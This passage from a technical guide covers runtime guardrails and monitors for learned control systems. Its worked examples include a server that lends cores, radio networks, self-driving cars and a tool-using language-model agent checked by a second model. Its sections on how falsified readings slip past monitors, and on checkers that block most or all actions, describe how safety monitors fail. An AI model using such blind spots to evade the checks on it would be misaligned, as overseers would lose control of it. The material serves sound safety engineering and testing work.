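Someone may falsify readings deliberately. The owner of a background job, for example, would get more cores if the customer's use looked lower. Measured error rates don't apply to falsified readings because a person chooses the error, and that person can keep the readings within the range that the guardrail accepts. A digital signature shows which device sent a reading and that nobody altered it on the way, but the device can sign a false value.

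Al-Eryani distinguishes falsified data from real load that phones add to a radio cell and report truthfully. In the second case, the monitor has correct data, so the outcome depends on how strong the fallback is. In a simulation, the guardrail kept the network safe with 2 extra sessions per period but not with 5, because the fallback could not offset the load from 5.

### What the usual remedies fix

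| Error | Averaging | Voting among three counters | A wider margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Reduces it, but may add lag | Reduces it | Covers errors up to the chosen size |
| Steady bias in one counter | No effect over time | Removes it if the other two are sound | Covers errors up to the chosen size |
| Shared fault | No effect | No effect | Covers errors up to the chosen size |
| Deliberate falsification | Unreliable | Works if only one counter is false | Works only if something limits the size of the false error |

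If the errors are independent, averaging n readings divides the typical error by √n, so nine readings cut it to a third. But nine readings taken 100 ms apart also add four steps of lag, which can make the average 12 cores too low. Taking the readings in quick succession avoids most of the lag, but averaging them reduces the error as much only if their errors are still independent.

The guardrail votes by taking the median, or middle value, of the three readings. Suppose the customer uses 19 cores, two working counters read 18 and 20, and a faulty one reads 4. The average is 14, while the median is 18. If at most one counter is faulty, the median always lies within the range of the working counters' readings.

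Voting can lose much of its benefit when even a small share of faults have a common cause. Suppose each of three counters is badly wrong in one step out of 1,000. If the faults are independent, two or more counters fail together in about 3 steps per million, or 2.6 steps a day. If 1% of each counter's faults have a cause that affects all three, those faults alone affect 10 steps per million, or 8.6 a day. Adding a different kind of sensor therefore often helps more than adding another copy of the same one.

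Calibration can remove a bias that a margin would only compensate for. An operator could run a test program that keeps exactly 8 cores busy and compare the counter's reading with the known load. The counter that misses a quarter of the work would read about 6. Noise of up to 2 cores could hide this difference in a single reading, but averaging works well because the load is constant. The test has to use more than one load because this counter is correct at zero, where the bias would not show.

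### A reading of 14 when the customer uses 19

Suppose the server's counter shows the customer using 14 cores when the customer is actually using 19. The policy proposes lending 10 cores. The change is permitted, the reading is recent, and readings of 14 appeared in the training data. The envelope test allows a loan of up to 10 cores, and the fallback is ready. The guardrail approves the loan, which leaves the customer 22 cores, and the log records the decision as sound.

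Demand may rise by 6 cores, to 25, before a correction can take effect, leaving the customer 3 cores short. If the counter stays 5 cores too low and demand keeps rising, the guardrail takes back cores at each step but remains up to 3 cores behind until it has recovered the whole loan. The test for impossible jumps between readings misses the error because every reading is too low by the same amount.

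Or's test of every state consistent with the evidence does not help either, because the true figure of 19 cores is outside the range of 12 to 16.

Allowing for an error of 5 cores instead of 2 would lower the limit at this reading to 7 cores and protect the customer. But it would also give up 3 cores whenever the counter was working properly, and it still wouldn't protect the customer from an error of 8 cores.

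A second source of evidence can protect the customer while leaving fewer cores idle. Suppose the server also estimates demand from the customer's incoming requests, and this estimate is 20 cores, accurate to within 3. True use is then between 17 and 23 cores according to the requests, but between 12 and 16 according to the counter. The ranges do not overlap, so at least one source is wrong. The guardrail can use the highest figure, 23 cores, without determining which source is wrong, because overestimating demand only leaves cores idle. The limit is then 32 − 23 − 6 = 3 cores.

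Waiting for the two sources to disagree would be less reliable. If the request estimate were correct at 19, its range would run from 16 to 22 and overlap the counter's range at 16, so a test would find no disagreement. If the guardrail always uses the highest value in either range, it assumes 22 and lends at most 4 cores. When both sources work, this rule lowers the limit only slightly. For example, if both give 14, the limit is 9 cores instead of 10.

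### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a protective function called MCAS acted on a false reading from one sensor. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. MCAS followed rules written by engineers and contained no learned model.

MCAS pushed the nose down when the wings appeared to meet the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air aircraft, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators traced the error to a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, because the same false reading could trigger it again after each correction by the pilots.

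On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left sensor worked at first, then its reading jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after takeoff, while the right sensor showed about 15. A test for sudden jumps might have caught this fault, but it would have missed the constant error on the Lion Air flight. Comparing the two sensors would have revealed both faults.

When two sensors disagree, their readings alone are not enough to tell which one is right. The server can assume the higher demand, because lending too little is harmless. MCAS had no equally safe choice, because pushing the nose down on a false reading and ignoring a real stall are both dangerous. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors and switches MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS also now acts only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always counteract it with the control column.

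These last two changes limit the damage from a false reading that passes the comparison. The 16-core cap on the server has the same purpose.

### Barrier functions that allow for measurement error

The barrier functions described earlier limit how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe set. If the controller calculates that limit from an estimated state, an error in the estimate can make an unsafe action look safe. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin to the condition:

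dh/dt − ε × (K₁ + K₂ × ‖u‖) ≥ −α(h),

where the controller calculates h and dh/dt from the estimate. ε is the largest possible error in the estimate, and ‖u‖ is the size of the command. K₁ and K₂ describe how sharply the terms of the condition can change from one state to a nearby one. The margin grows with the command because an error in the state also makes the command's effect uncertain.

In the earlier example of a car following another, α(h) was 0.5 × h per second, so the car could close the gap at up to 10 m/s when it had 20 m to spare. If the measured distance may be wrong by 2 m, the margin is 0.5 × 2 = 1 m/s, and the limit falls to 9 m/s. At a measured 2 m to spare, the car may not close the gap at all, because the true spare distance may be zero. K₂ is zero here because a given closing speed has the same effect at every distance.

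Dean and colleagues prove that a system that starts in the safe set and meets this condition stays there. The proof assumes that the error bound is correct and that, in every state, some command meets the condition. A large error can make such a command impossible. If one more unit of command improves the condition by less than ε × K₂, it raises the required margin by more than it contributes, so a stronger command cannot help. Engineers often soften the condition so that the controller can always find a command, but the strict guarantee is then lost.

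When a learned model estimates the state from camera images, the error bound depends on the training data. Dean and colleagues model it as

error ≤ Lγ + σ / √n,

where n is the number of training examples within a distance γ of the present state, and L and σ are constants. Halving the second term takes four times as many nearby examples, so they recommend collecting the most data where the barrier condition leaves the least room for error. They also point out that machine-learning research usually studies average error, while this guarantee needs a limit that holds at every state.

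They tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured tilt, an ordinary barrier function let the vehicle leave the safe set, but the robust version kept it inside. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 images estimated the tilt and position. The largest error in that run was 0.201, just above the 0.2 that the controller allowed for, so the proof did not strictly cover the run. They also estimated K₁ and K₂ by sampling a grid of states, which can miss the highest values.

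### Recent versions and their costs

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proposes another robust barrier condition. Rober, Jia and How (2026) write in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* that engineers can build it from any existing barrier function, but that it has two settings that do not adjust to the size of the error.

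Other methods look for a single command that is safe in every state the system might be in. This can leave a robot unable to decide which way to steer around an obstacle. If the robot may be slightly left or right of the obstacle's centre, steering left is best in some possible states and steering right in others.

Rober and colleagues propose a compromise that uses the worst possible state to predict how the system would move without a command, but only the estimated state to predict the command's effect. After choosing an action, the controller can run a further calculation that sometimes proves the action safe. A faster version, which has no safety guarantee, uses a neural network to set the size of the safety margin. The network is trained first to imitate the worst-case calculation and then by trial and error in simulation.

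The table gives results for 1,000 runs in which a simulated drone had to fly past an obstacle, at the higher of two reported error levels.

| Method | Collisions | Ran out of time | Computing time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Robust version, low fixed setting | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Robust version, high fixed setting | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
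| One command for all possible states | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Compromise with a worst-case calculation | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Compromise with a learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

All but one of these methods would run within the 5 ms that the server example allows for checking, but the team measured the times on a powerful desktop computer. Even with no collisions in 1,000 runs, the true collision rate could be as high as about 0.3%. The comparison did not include Dean and colleagues' method.

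The team also tested a four-legged robot that had to walk past two obstacles using only its own estimate of its position. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the team added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot avoided a collision in seven of ten trials with the ordinary barrier function and in all ten with the learned margin. If the two methods were equally safe, all three collisions would still happen with the ordinary one about 11% of the time, so these trials alone are weak evidence that the learned margin is safer.

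Each simulation run had one constant error, so the simulations tested steady bias instead of changing noise. In both the simulations and the robot trials, the error stayed within the limit the engineers had entered. Rober and colleagues had measured beforehand how far the robot's estimate could drift. The server's 5-core error exceeds its assumed limit of 2, and none of these methods would correct that.

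*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) combines the estimated state with a backup controller and proves that, under stated conditions, the true system stays safe. Each new measurement shifts the estimate, which can make the safety filter switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe set. Allowing for these shifts in advance reduced the switching.

### Monitors with known error rates

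If faults occur at random, an engineer can measure how often the monitor misses one and estimate the remaining risk. Al-Eryani describes a 2026 paper in which Kaczmarek measures a monitor's miss rate, false-alarm rate and reaction time, then calculates a limit on the risk of failure over a given period.

In a simple version of the calculation, the monitor misses each fault independently with probability m. Over n faults,

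P(at least one miss) = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

If the server's counter goes badly wrong once a month and the monitor misses 5% of such faults, the chance that it misses at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

The 5% miss rate applies only to the mix of faults in the test. Suppose the engineer injected 95 sudden jumps and 5 slow drifts, and the monitor caught every jump and missed every drift. On a server where half the faults are drifts, it would miss 50% of all faults. A person who falsifies readings can choose only errors that the monitor misses, so the measured rate gives no upper limit on the risk.

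### Two states with the same readings

With some wrong readings, no monitor can avoid both missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose the server has lent 10 cores and its only counter reads 14. If the customer really uses 14 cores, the loan is safe. If the customer uses 19, the counter is wrong and the loan is unsafe. A monitor that uses only this counter receives the same input in both cases, so it must respond the same way. Leaving the loan in place misses the danger in the second case, and taking the cores back raises a false alarm in the first. More computing power or a better model would not help.

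If the first counter disagrees with a second that reads 19, and either may be wrong, we can't tell how many cores the customer is using, because one reading supports each possibility. If a third counter also reads 19 and at most one of the three is wrong, the customer must be using 19 cores.

In a single-author preprint, Al-Eryani, who works for the company NeuroBazar, applies this reasoning to learned control of mobile networks. The preprint considers a network in which up to q of the measurement channels may give false measurements. The required condition, 2q-sparse observability, is that the remaining measurements still determine the network's state after any 2q channels are removed.

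The number is 2q because two competing explanations of the same readings can each require a different set of q channels to be wrong, and only the remaining channels can distinguish between them. With three identical counters and q = 1, one counter remains after any two are removed, so the condition holds. It fails with two counters because none remains.

The theorem covers monitors that switch to the fallback only after the system has left a specified region, so they never raise false alarms inside it. Such a monitor keeps the system safe against q false channels if and only if the condition holds. The theorem assumes a linear model of the network, no measurement noise, no reaction delay, and a policy that can drive the network into the states that cannot be detected from the readings.

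With noise, the condition is still necessary, because two states with identical readings remain indistinguishable when the same noise affects both. But it is no longer sufficient, because noise can also prevent the monitor from telling apart states that it could otherwise distinguish.

A monitor can stay safe without meeting the condition if false alarms are acceptable. It acts on the most dangerous state that fits the readings. On the server, if the counters read 14 and 19, it would assume 19 cores, plus the usual allowance for error. However, a single false high reading can then stop all lending.

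For noise of limited size, Al-Eryani calculates when this cautious monitor avoids unnecessary switches:

γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀),

where v is the size of the noise, the policy should keep control up to a load deviation of τ₀, and the monitor switches at τ. The number γ describes how strongly the measurements respond to a dangerous change in the state after the removal of the 2q most useful channels. In the example network, γ is 0.913, τ is 0.30 and τ₀ is 0.20. The monitor can therefore tolerate noise up to 0.913 × 0.10 / 2 = 0.046, on a scale where 1 is an overload.

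In a noise-free simulation with false readings, this monitor switched at step 13 and kept the network safe. When it instead used a state estimate from the start of its observation period without updating it, it switched at step 18, two steps after the network had left the safe set. With a simple least-squares estimate, which the preprint calls current practice, the switch came at step 14 and the network also stayed safe in this test, but this method does not guarantee safety.

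A monitor that only compares messages from several learned agents has no such protection. In another simulation, a trust score based on agreement detected one agent that reported a wrong value, but it did not detect the danger when all the agents reasoned correctly from false data.

### How three trusted counters changed the result

The main example is a simulated ring of six radio cells. Six measurement channels depend on reports from phones, which someone could falsify. The other channels are counters inside the base stations, which the analysis treats as trustworthy. The table gives the largest number of false channels the monitor can tolerate.

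| Trusted counters | If any channel may be false | If only phone-based channels may be false |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

If nobody can falsify the three counters, the tolerable number for the same network rises from two to six. Load moves between neighbouring cells in a known way, so three counters are enough to determine the state of all six cells, and the monitor can ignore the phones. With two counters, it still needs some phone data, so trusting the counters brings no benefit.

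The server equivalent would be one reliable counter for the customer's total use, which could replace any number of doubtful ones. But it is hard to find a counter that nobody can influence. A base station may correctly add up figures that phones have distorted, so its total can be unreliable even though nobody forged it. In a version of the analysis that allows for partial influence, the network tolerated a shift of up to about 0.13 in every phone-based channel, on the same scale where 1 is an overload.

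The monitor may also not need the full state. For the server's safety envelope, it needs the customer's total use, but not which programs are using the cores. In the six-cell network with two trusted counters, replacing a limit on each cell with a limit on total load raised the number of false channels the system could tolerate from one to three. This change helped in 78% of 32 simulated networks, but did nothing in those where the cells formed a one-way chain. A limit on total load also allows one cell to be overloaded while others are lightly loaded, so it suits only systems where that is harmless.

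These numbers are sensitive to errors in the network model. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from simulated data, with an error of about 0.14%, an exact test wrongly raised the tolerable number from one to three. Counting only channels that reveal the state by more than a stated minimum gave the correct answer. An operator should therefore ask what minimum was used to calculate any such figure.

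The evidence consists of proofs and simulations, with no test on a working network. The software that tries every combination of false channels is too slow for a fast control loop. The argument about two states with identical readings is easy to check and doesn't depend on the simulations. The figures of two and six come from one small network.

### Independent functions in Synergistic Simplex

A guardrail can also use a learned model as a second source of evidence, but safety standards usually forbid this because nobody can verify the model. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) works out when it is acceptable, using a self-driving car as the example.

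The car has a learned obstacle detector and a simpler, verified one that uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The verified detector is certain to find an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the detection method. This sets a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the verified detector does not know where the lanes are, so the car may brake for an obstacle beside its path. The learned part of the system does detect lanes.

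Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use a learned function only if that function neither feeds the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. This rule allows lane detection but excludes a step that prepares images for the obstacle detector, because a single fault there could affect both the detector and the safety layer.

If lane detection works, a fault in the learned obstacle detector still cannot cause a collision under the stated assumptions. If both functions fail, the risk is higher than in the older design, which ignored lanes. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault causes a failure directly, f₂ the same chance for an obstacle-detection fault, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault corrupts the safety layer. The total risk when both have failed is

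f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃.

With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.5 and f₃ = 0.5, the risk is 40%, compared with 20% for the older design and 60% with no safety layer. Bansal and colleagues accept the higher risk than in the older design because neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails. They also write that using lane data adds no new failure modes, which is hard to reconcile with their formula. The older design would brake for an obstacle that the new one might wrongly place in another lane.

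In simulation, the team made the learned detector miss a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unprotected car crashed in all ten runs, while both protected designs stopped every time. When it was in a neighbouring lane, the older protected design completed the route in one run out of ten and the new one in seven.

In a separate test, the safety layer sent information about the obstacle to the planning software instead of braking at once. The car then completed the route in 29 of 39 runs. In all 29, the planner changed lanes early enough.

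This design protects against mistakes by the learned detector, but not against false sensor data. It treats lane and obstacle detection as independent functions, but both use the same cameras and LiDAR, and in the test the same neural network performed both. The definition of independence allows this sharing, although dirt on a camera could disable both functions at once. The analysis also assumes that no sensor fails and that every obstacle stands still.

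On the server, a learned estimate of demand from incoming requests could help check the core counter. This check would be much less useful if the model also took the counter's readings as input, because a false reading of 14 could then lower both estimates.

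## Testing the guarded system

A guardrail can fail because an assumption behind its limits is wrong, its code has a fault, or the live system behaves unexpectedly. No single test covers all of these, so engineers run several in order, starting with recorded data and ending with a small live deployment. They should then find most faults before any can harm a customer.

### The order of the tests

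| Stage | What happens | What it can find | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay | The policy and guardrail process recorded readings | Coding errors and false alarms on ordinary days | How the system would have reacted to different decisions |
| 2. Closed-loop simulation | A simulated system responds to each decision | Rapid switching and unsafe sequences of decisions | Effects that the simulator leaves out |
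| 3. Fault injection | The tester breaks parts of the system, singly and together | Misses, slow recovery and shared dependencies | Faults that nobody thought of |
| 4. Shadow running | The software receives live data, but the server ignores its decisions | Late decisions and gaps in the live data | The effects of its decisions |
| 5. Small live share | The software controls a few servers | Effects on real customers | Rare failures |

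In simulation and fault injection, the engineer should run the policy alone, the fallback alone and the guarded policy. Comparing the guarded policy with the policy alone shows which failures the guardrail prevents and how much performance it gives up. Running the fallback alone shows whether the learned policy is worth having, which is why Rotman and colleagues used it as a baseline for video streaming. On live servers, the policy should never run without its guardrail, so the last stage compares only the guarded policy and the fallback.

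All versions of the system need to run under the same conditions, including the same demand at every step and the same faults at the same moments. If the policy ran alone on Monday and with its guardrail on Tuesday, differences in conditions between the two days could hide the guardrail's effect.

### What a replay can show

A replay works well when the policy's decisions have little effect on what the system measures. If the server's log contains the customer's demand at every step, an engineer can calculate how many cores would have remained after any loan, even one the server never made.

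Rzadca and colleagues (2020) used replays in this way to tune Autopilot, a Google system that sets memory and processor limits for programs. The method fails when a limit is too low, because a program that runs out of memory stops. The load may then rise because other programs take over its work, or fall because users give up. The replays ignored these effects. The team accepted this omission because such events were rare and it also monitored the system in production.

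On the server, a customer that runs short of cores would fall behind on its requests and need more cores in the following steps. A replay would continue with the recorded demand, so it would understate how long the shortage lasts.

The bias is worse when every decision affects the next measurement. In video streaming, the measured download speed depends on both the network and the chosen bitrate. *CausalSim* (2022) corrects for this using data from a trial that assigns an algorithm to each session at random. It estimates the hidden network conditions and how each decision changed the measurements, then predicts the measurements under a new algorithm. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) describes another way to get suitable data, in which the existing controller occasionally picks a random bitrate and the analysis uses only those decisions. On a guarded system,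 these random choices would also have to pass the release check.

### Blocking changes later proposals

A guardrail can also change what the policy proposes next. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that recordings made without a guardrail may contain no information about this effect.

The proof uses two systems that each make two proposals. In both, the first proposal is unsafe with probability q, and the monitor gives every proposal the same score, so the score can't distinguish safe proposals from unsafe ones. If the first proposal goes ahead, the second is always safe. Unguarded recordings of the two systems therefore look identical.

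The systems differ only after a block. System A then makes a safe proposal, while system B makes one that is unsafe with probability p. A guardrail that must never release an unsafe action has to block the first proposal in both systems, and the second one in system B. The average number of safe proposals that it blocks is

A: 1 − q

B: (1 − q) + (1 − p).

If q and p are both 0.1, the guardrail blocks 0.9 safe proposals per run in system A and 1.8 in system B. No number of unguarded recordings is enough to determine which figure applies.

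The server could behave like system B if the policy also reads how much background work is waiting. Without a guardrail, the queue stays short. When the guardrail blocks loans, the queue grows and the policy proposes larger loans, which the guardrail also blocks. The old log would not show the longer queue or the larger proposals.

Ray also tested the effect on a language-model agent that uses software tools. A second language model checked each tool call and could block it. The table gives results for 949 runs under each arrangement.

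| Result | No guardrail | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | None | 78% | 12% |
| Runs with an unsafe outcome | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

In a separate test, Ray ran the same 389 tasks with and without each checker. For the strict checker, 34 tasks were unsafe only without it and 5 only with it. For the lenient checker, the numbers were 29 and 22. A test on recorded calls could have shown the lenient checker preventing the 29 failures, but it would have missed the 22 new ones. Some of these differences may be chance, since a language model can act differently when it repeats a task. Running every task twice without a checker would show how many outcomes change by chance.

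The experiment did not involve an adaptation policy, so its results are only weak evidence of how large the effect would be on a server. The proof applies to any system in which blocking a proposal can change later ones, so such a system needs to be tested with the guardrail active.

### How REGUARD searches for the worst cases

A closed-loop simulation is only useful if it includes the conditions in which the policy does badly. Hè and colleagues built REGUARD, which uses a second learned program to search for high-regret scenarios for network controllers. At each step, this program observes how the controller responded to the last network conditions and then sets the next ones, such as bandwidth, packet loss or delay. Its reward is the controller's estimated regret. Operators can restrict the search to realistic conditions, for example by capping packet loss.

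To test Sage, which controls sending rates, REGUARD runs four emulated networks side by side. One uses Sage, and the other three use the hand-designed controllers BBR, Cubic and NewReno. Each network has its own packets and queues, but the link changes at the same moment in all four. If one network gets out of sync with the others, REGUARD discards the comparison.

The search comes with a guarantee:

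R(found) ≥ R(worst) − ε − δ,

where R is regret, ε is how far the search fell short of the best result it could have reached, and δ is how far the reference controllers fall short of the best possible policy in the worst scenario. Nobody knows ε or δ exactly. A large result therefore proves that the controller can do at least that badly, but a small one does not prove that it is safe.

### How REGUARD turns failures into rules

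For each decision in a bad scenario, REGUARD compares the policy's action with that of the reference controller that did best, and labels the decision "back off", "push harder" or "leave alone". A rule learner then looks for simple combinations of measurements that predict the label, with thresholds taken from normal traffic. One rule for Sage is to push harder when packet loss is in its top 5%, delay is in its lowest quarter and the delivery rate is in its lowest tenth.

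When a rule for Sage applies, the guardrail moves the sending rate by one fixed step. The other two controllers choose from a list, so the guardrail removes the risky options and picks the remaining one that the policy ranks highest. REGUARD then searches for failures in the protected controller, adds them to its data and relearns all the rules from scratch.

The search found that when bandwidth fell from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage took 9.15 s to restore half of its earlier sending window (the amount of data it allows in transit), while BBR took 0.05 s. It also found a scenario in which Park, which distributes jobs among ten servers, sent 97.3% of the small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle.

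### What REGUARD measured

The table gives the average gap between each controller and its reference. After adding each round of rules, the team searched for new scenarios that would make the controllers fail, so the last two columns show how the protected controllers performed in those new scenarios.

| Controller | Normal conditions | First search | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
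| Sage (sending rate) | 1.7% | 63.8% | 15.3% | 3.8% |
| Park (load balancing) | 0.3% | 33.5% | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Pensieve (video), logarithmic scale | 1.09 | 4.84 | 1.93 | 1.24 |

Another part of the paper gives Park's first gap as 43.5%. The abstract reports a 43–64% loss for all three controllers, but the detailed results give percentages only for Sage and Park.

The Pensieve result is harder to interpret. Each unit on its scale is a factor of ten. The reference also chooses bitrates with full knowledge of the bandwidth over the next few pieces of video, so part of the gap arises because Pensieve lacks that knowledge. Some scenarios also had almost no bandwidth. In the largest mismatch, the link carried 0.001 megabits per second, Pensieve chose 4.3 megabits per second and the reference chose 0.3. Four seconds of video would take almost five hours to download at Pensieve's bitrate and 20 minutes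 at the reference's. The calculated regret is huge even though neither bitrate would be any use to a viewer.

The evidence for Sage and Park is stronger. The first round of rules also reduced the gap in normal conditions, by 33% for Sage and 36% for Park. The rules worked less evenly on bad scenarios from other search methods. They closed at least 90% of Sage's gap on two sets, but 68% and 36% of Park's. Simple random testing had already found a 40.7% gap for Sage, so trying it is a reasonable first step before building a search of this kind.

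The rules raised Sage's average decision time from 41% of its 10 ms interval to between 48% and 50%. The highest averages for Pensieve and Park were 32% and 7% of the time available. Hè and colleagues conclude that protection always fits within the time available, but these figures are averages, and an assessor would need the slowest times to check this.

### Injecting faults singly and together

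Testing starts with single faults because their effects are easier to trace. The SOL paper, for example, injects bad data, a bad model and delays separately. Tests on the server would also include a counter stuck at 14, a lost network link and a stopped timer.

Two faults that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. If the guardrail program crashes with 10 cores on loan, the independent timer returns them. If only the timer stops, the guardrail still adjusts the loan at every step, and nobody notices the fault. If both stop, the loan stays in place and the customer is left with 22 cores, even if its demand rises. Ten kinds of fault make 45 pairs, which an automated test can cover. The test should start with pairs in which one fault disables the protection against the other.

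The timing of a fault matters as much as its type. A fault is hardest for the server to handle just after a reading, when demand is starting to rise by 3 cores per step. The tester should check that each fault took effect, because a fault that didn't can look like a successful recovery.

### Shadow running and the small live share

In shadow running, the policy and guardrail run on the live server, but the server keeps using its older rule or lends no cores. The engineer can measure how often decisions are late on the real hardware, readings go missing and the monitor raises an alarm. The shadow software also uses processor time, so it may slow the live system.

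The engineer should choose the servers for the small live trial at random. Otherwise, the trial may include only quiet customers who agreed to take part. A lower cap, such as 4 cores instead of 16, limits the harm from an unknown fault. The operators should decide before the trial which results would stop it.

Random assignment is not always possible. Google needed the owners' consent to move important programs to the automatic system, so Rzadca and colleagues ran randomised trials only on small groups. They relied mainly on observations of 20,000 programs, 5,000 from each of four groups that set their limits differently. They also compared 500 programs before and after the switch to the automatic system, but they note that these 500 included only programs that had switched successfully.

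*Take it to the Limit* (Bashir, Deng and colleagues, 2021) describes a related system that predicts a machine's peak use so that it can allocate programs more processor time than the machine has. The researchers simulated it on a recorded Google workload, then deployed it on live machines in Google's data centres, where it raised usable processor capacity by 10–16%.

Live trials are too small to replace the earlier tests. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining many imperfect offline tests with a few real ones, and continuing to evaluate the system after deployment. Live trials can also help check the simulator. If it predicted 5 false alarms a day and the live servers produce 50, its other predictions need checking too.

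### What to measure

| Measure | What to count on the server |
|---|---|
| Violations | How often the customer runs short of cores, by how many and for how long |
| Misses | The share of dangerous situations in which the guardrail failed to act |
| False alarms | Unnecessary switches to the fallback per day |
| Time in fallback | The share of the day when the policy is not in control |
| Recovery time | The time from a fault until the customer has enough cores, and separately until the policy resumes |
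| Missed deadlines | The number of late decisions, and the longest delay |
| Lost performance | Core-hours lent by the policy alone minus those lent by the guarded policy |

Tests should count misses and violations separately, because the guardrail can miss a stuck counter without causing a shortage. They should also measure how severe each violation is, since being 1 core short for one step is much less serious than being 10 cores short for a minute.

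False alarms are hard to count in a live system because nobody sees what would have happened without the switch to the fallback. In simulation, the engineer can repeat the same run without the guardrail. If the customer never runs short in that run, the switch was unnecessary.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, reduce the comparison to three numbers. Let S be the average safety score and M the average score for useful work. Then

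safety gain = S(guarded) − S(policy alone)

residual hazard = S(perfect model) − S(guarded)

availability cost = M(policy alone) − M(guarded).

The first two add up to the hazard of the policy alone. The safety gain can be negative, because an unnecessary intervention may cause harm. Guerin and colleagues also stress that the results apply only to the tested model and conditions, so a monitor's good score on one policy does not carry over to another.

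### A guardrail that blocks everything

A guardrail that never lets the policy act has no misses. Suppose an engineer runs 10,000 simulated surges in demand, with these invented results.

| Result | Policy alone | Guarded policy | Fallback alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the customer ran short | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Average loan | 8 cores | 6 cores | 0 cores |
| Safety gain | None | 0.009 | 0.010 |
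| Residual hazard | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Availability cost | None | 2 cores | 8 cores |

If a test measures only safety, always using the fallback scores best, but the learned policy then adds nothing. Overall accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction by favoring a monitor that never raises an alarm, which would be right in 99% of these runs. A test report therefore needs to include misses, false alarms and lost performance.

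*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports figures for monitors on a vision model that helps aircraft land. Together, the monitors rejected about half of the model's errors, with an availability cost of about 0.3. Adding monitors caught more errors but also raised the availability cost.

Calibration can unintentionally produce a guardrail that blocks everything. Ray tested 23 language models as judges of 132 instructions, 35 of them unsafe. When the target was to miss at most 5% of the unsafe instructions, calibration set every judge's threshold to block everything. Each calibration used at most 18 unsafe instructions, too few for the conformal formula to support a target below 1/19, or about 5.3%. With a 10% target, one judge missed only 1% of the unsafe instructions but blocked 78% of the safe ones.

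### How many trials are enough

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a failure rate below p with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

For a rate of 1 in 100,000, the test needs 299,572 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 trials if one fails.

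The server makes 300,000 decisions in 8 hours and 20 minutes, but successive decisions are not independent. A quiet night may contain hundreds of thousands of easy decisions and no surge. If demand changes so slowly that all decisions in a 10 s stretch succeed or fail together, each stretch counts as one trial, and the test takes about 35 days. If whole days succeed or fail together, the test takes 300,000 server-days. A thousand servers could complete that in 300 days, but only if no single software fault could affect them all.

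The target may also be too weak. At 1 failure in 100,000 decisions, the server would still fail eight or nine times a day. Supporting a claim that it fails at most once a year would take about 950 million decisions, or three years of operation on one server, even if every decision counted as an independent trial.

Ray uses a bound that holds even when the steps are not independent. If each of H steps has at most a δ/H chance of an unsafe action, the whole run has at most a δ chance of containing one. For a 5% limit over a day on the server, the chance per decision must be below about 1 in 17 million.

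Fault injection can reduce the number of trials. Suppose the server's records show that a dangerous fault occurs in at most 1 decision in 1,000. The combined rate then stays below 1 in 100,000 if the guardrail fails in fewer than 1% of those faults. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 299 independent injected faults without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. The calculation applies only if the injected faults resemble real ones, and it leaves out kinds of fault that nobody injected.

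### A checklist for an assessor

Ray proposes a minimum reporting standard for guardrails that covers the rules and trusted data, the error rates at the threshold in use, how blocking affects later behaviour, and the assumptions behind any guarantee. The checklist adds the points specific to a fast adaptation policy.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| What exactly did the team test? | Version numbers for the policy, guardrail and fallback, and a list of later changes |
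| Which assumptions support the limits? | The source of each number, and the harm if it is wrong |
| Is the guarded policy worth using? | Results for the policy alone, the fallback alone and the guarded policy under the same conditions |
| How often does the monitor make mistakes? | Misses and false alarms at the threshold in use |
| Does blocking change later proposals? | Paired closed-loop runs with and without the guardrail |
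| How hard did the team look for failures? | The search method, its limits and the worst case it found |
| Does the fallback survive the faults that trigger it? | Results for single faults and pairs, including a reading stuck at a normal value |
| Does the guardrail meet its deadline? | The slowest times on the live hardware under heavy load |
| Do the trials support the claimed failure rate? | The number of independent trials, and the reason for treating them as independent |
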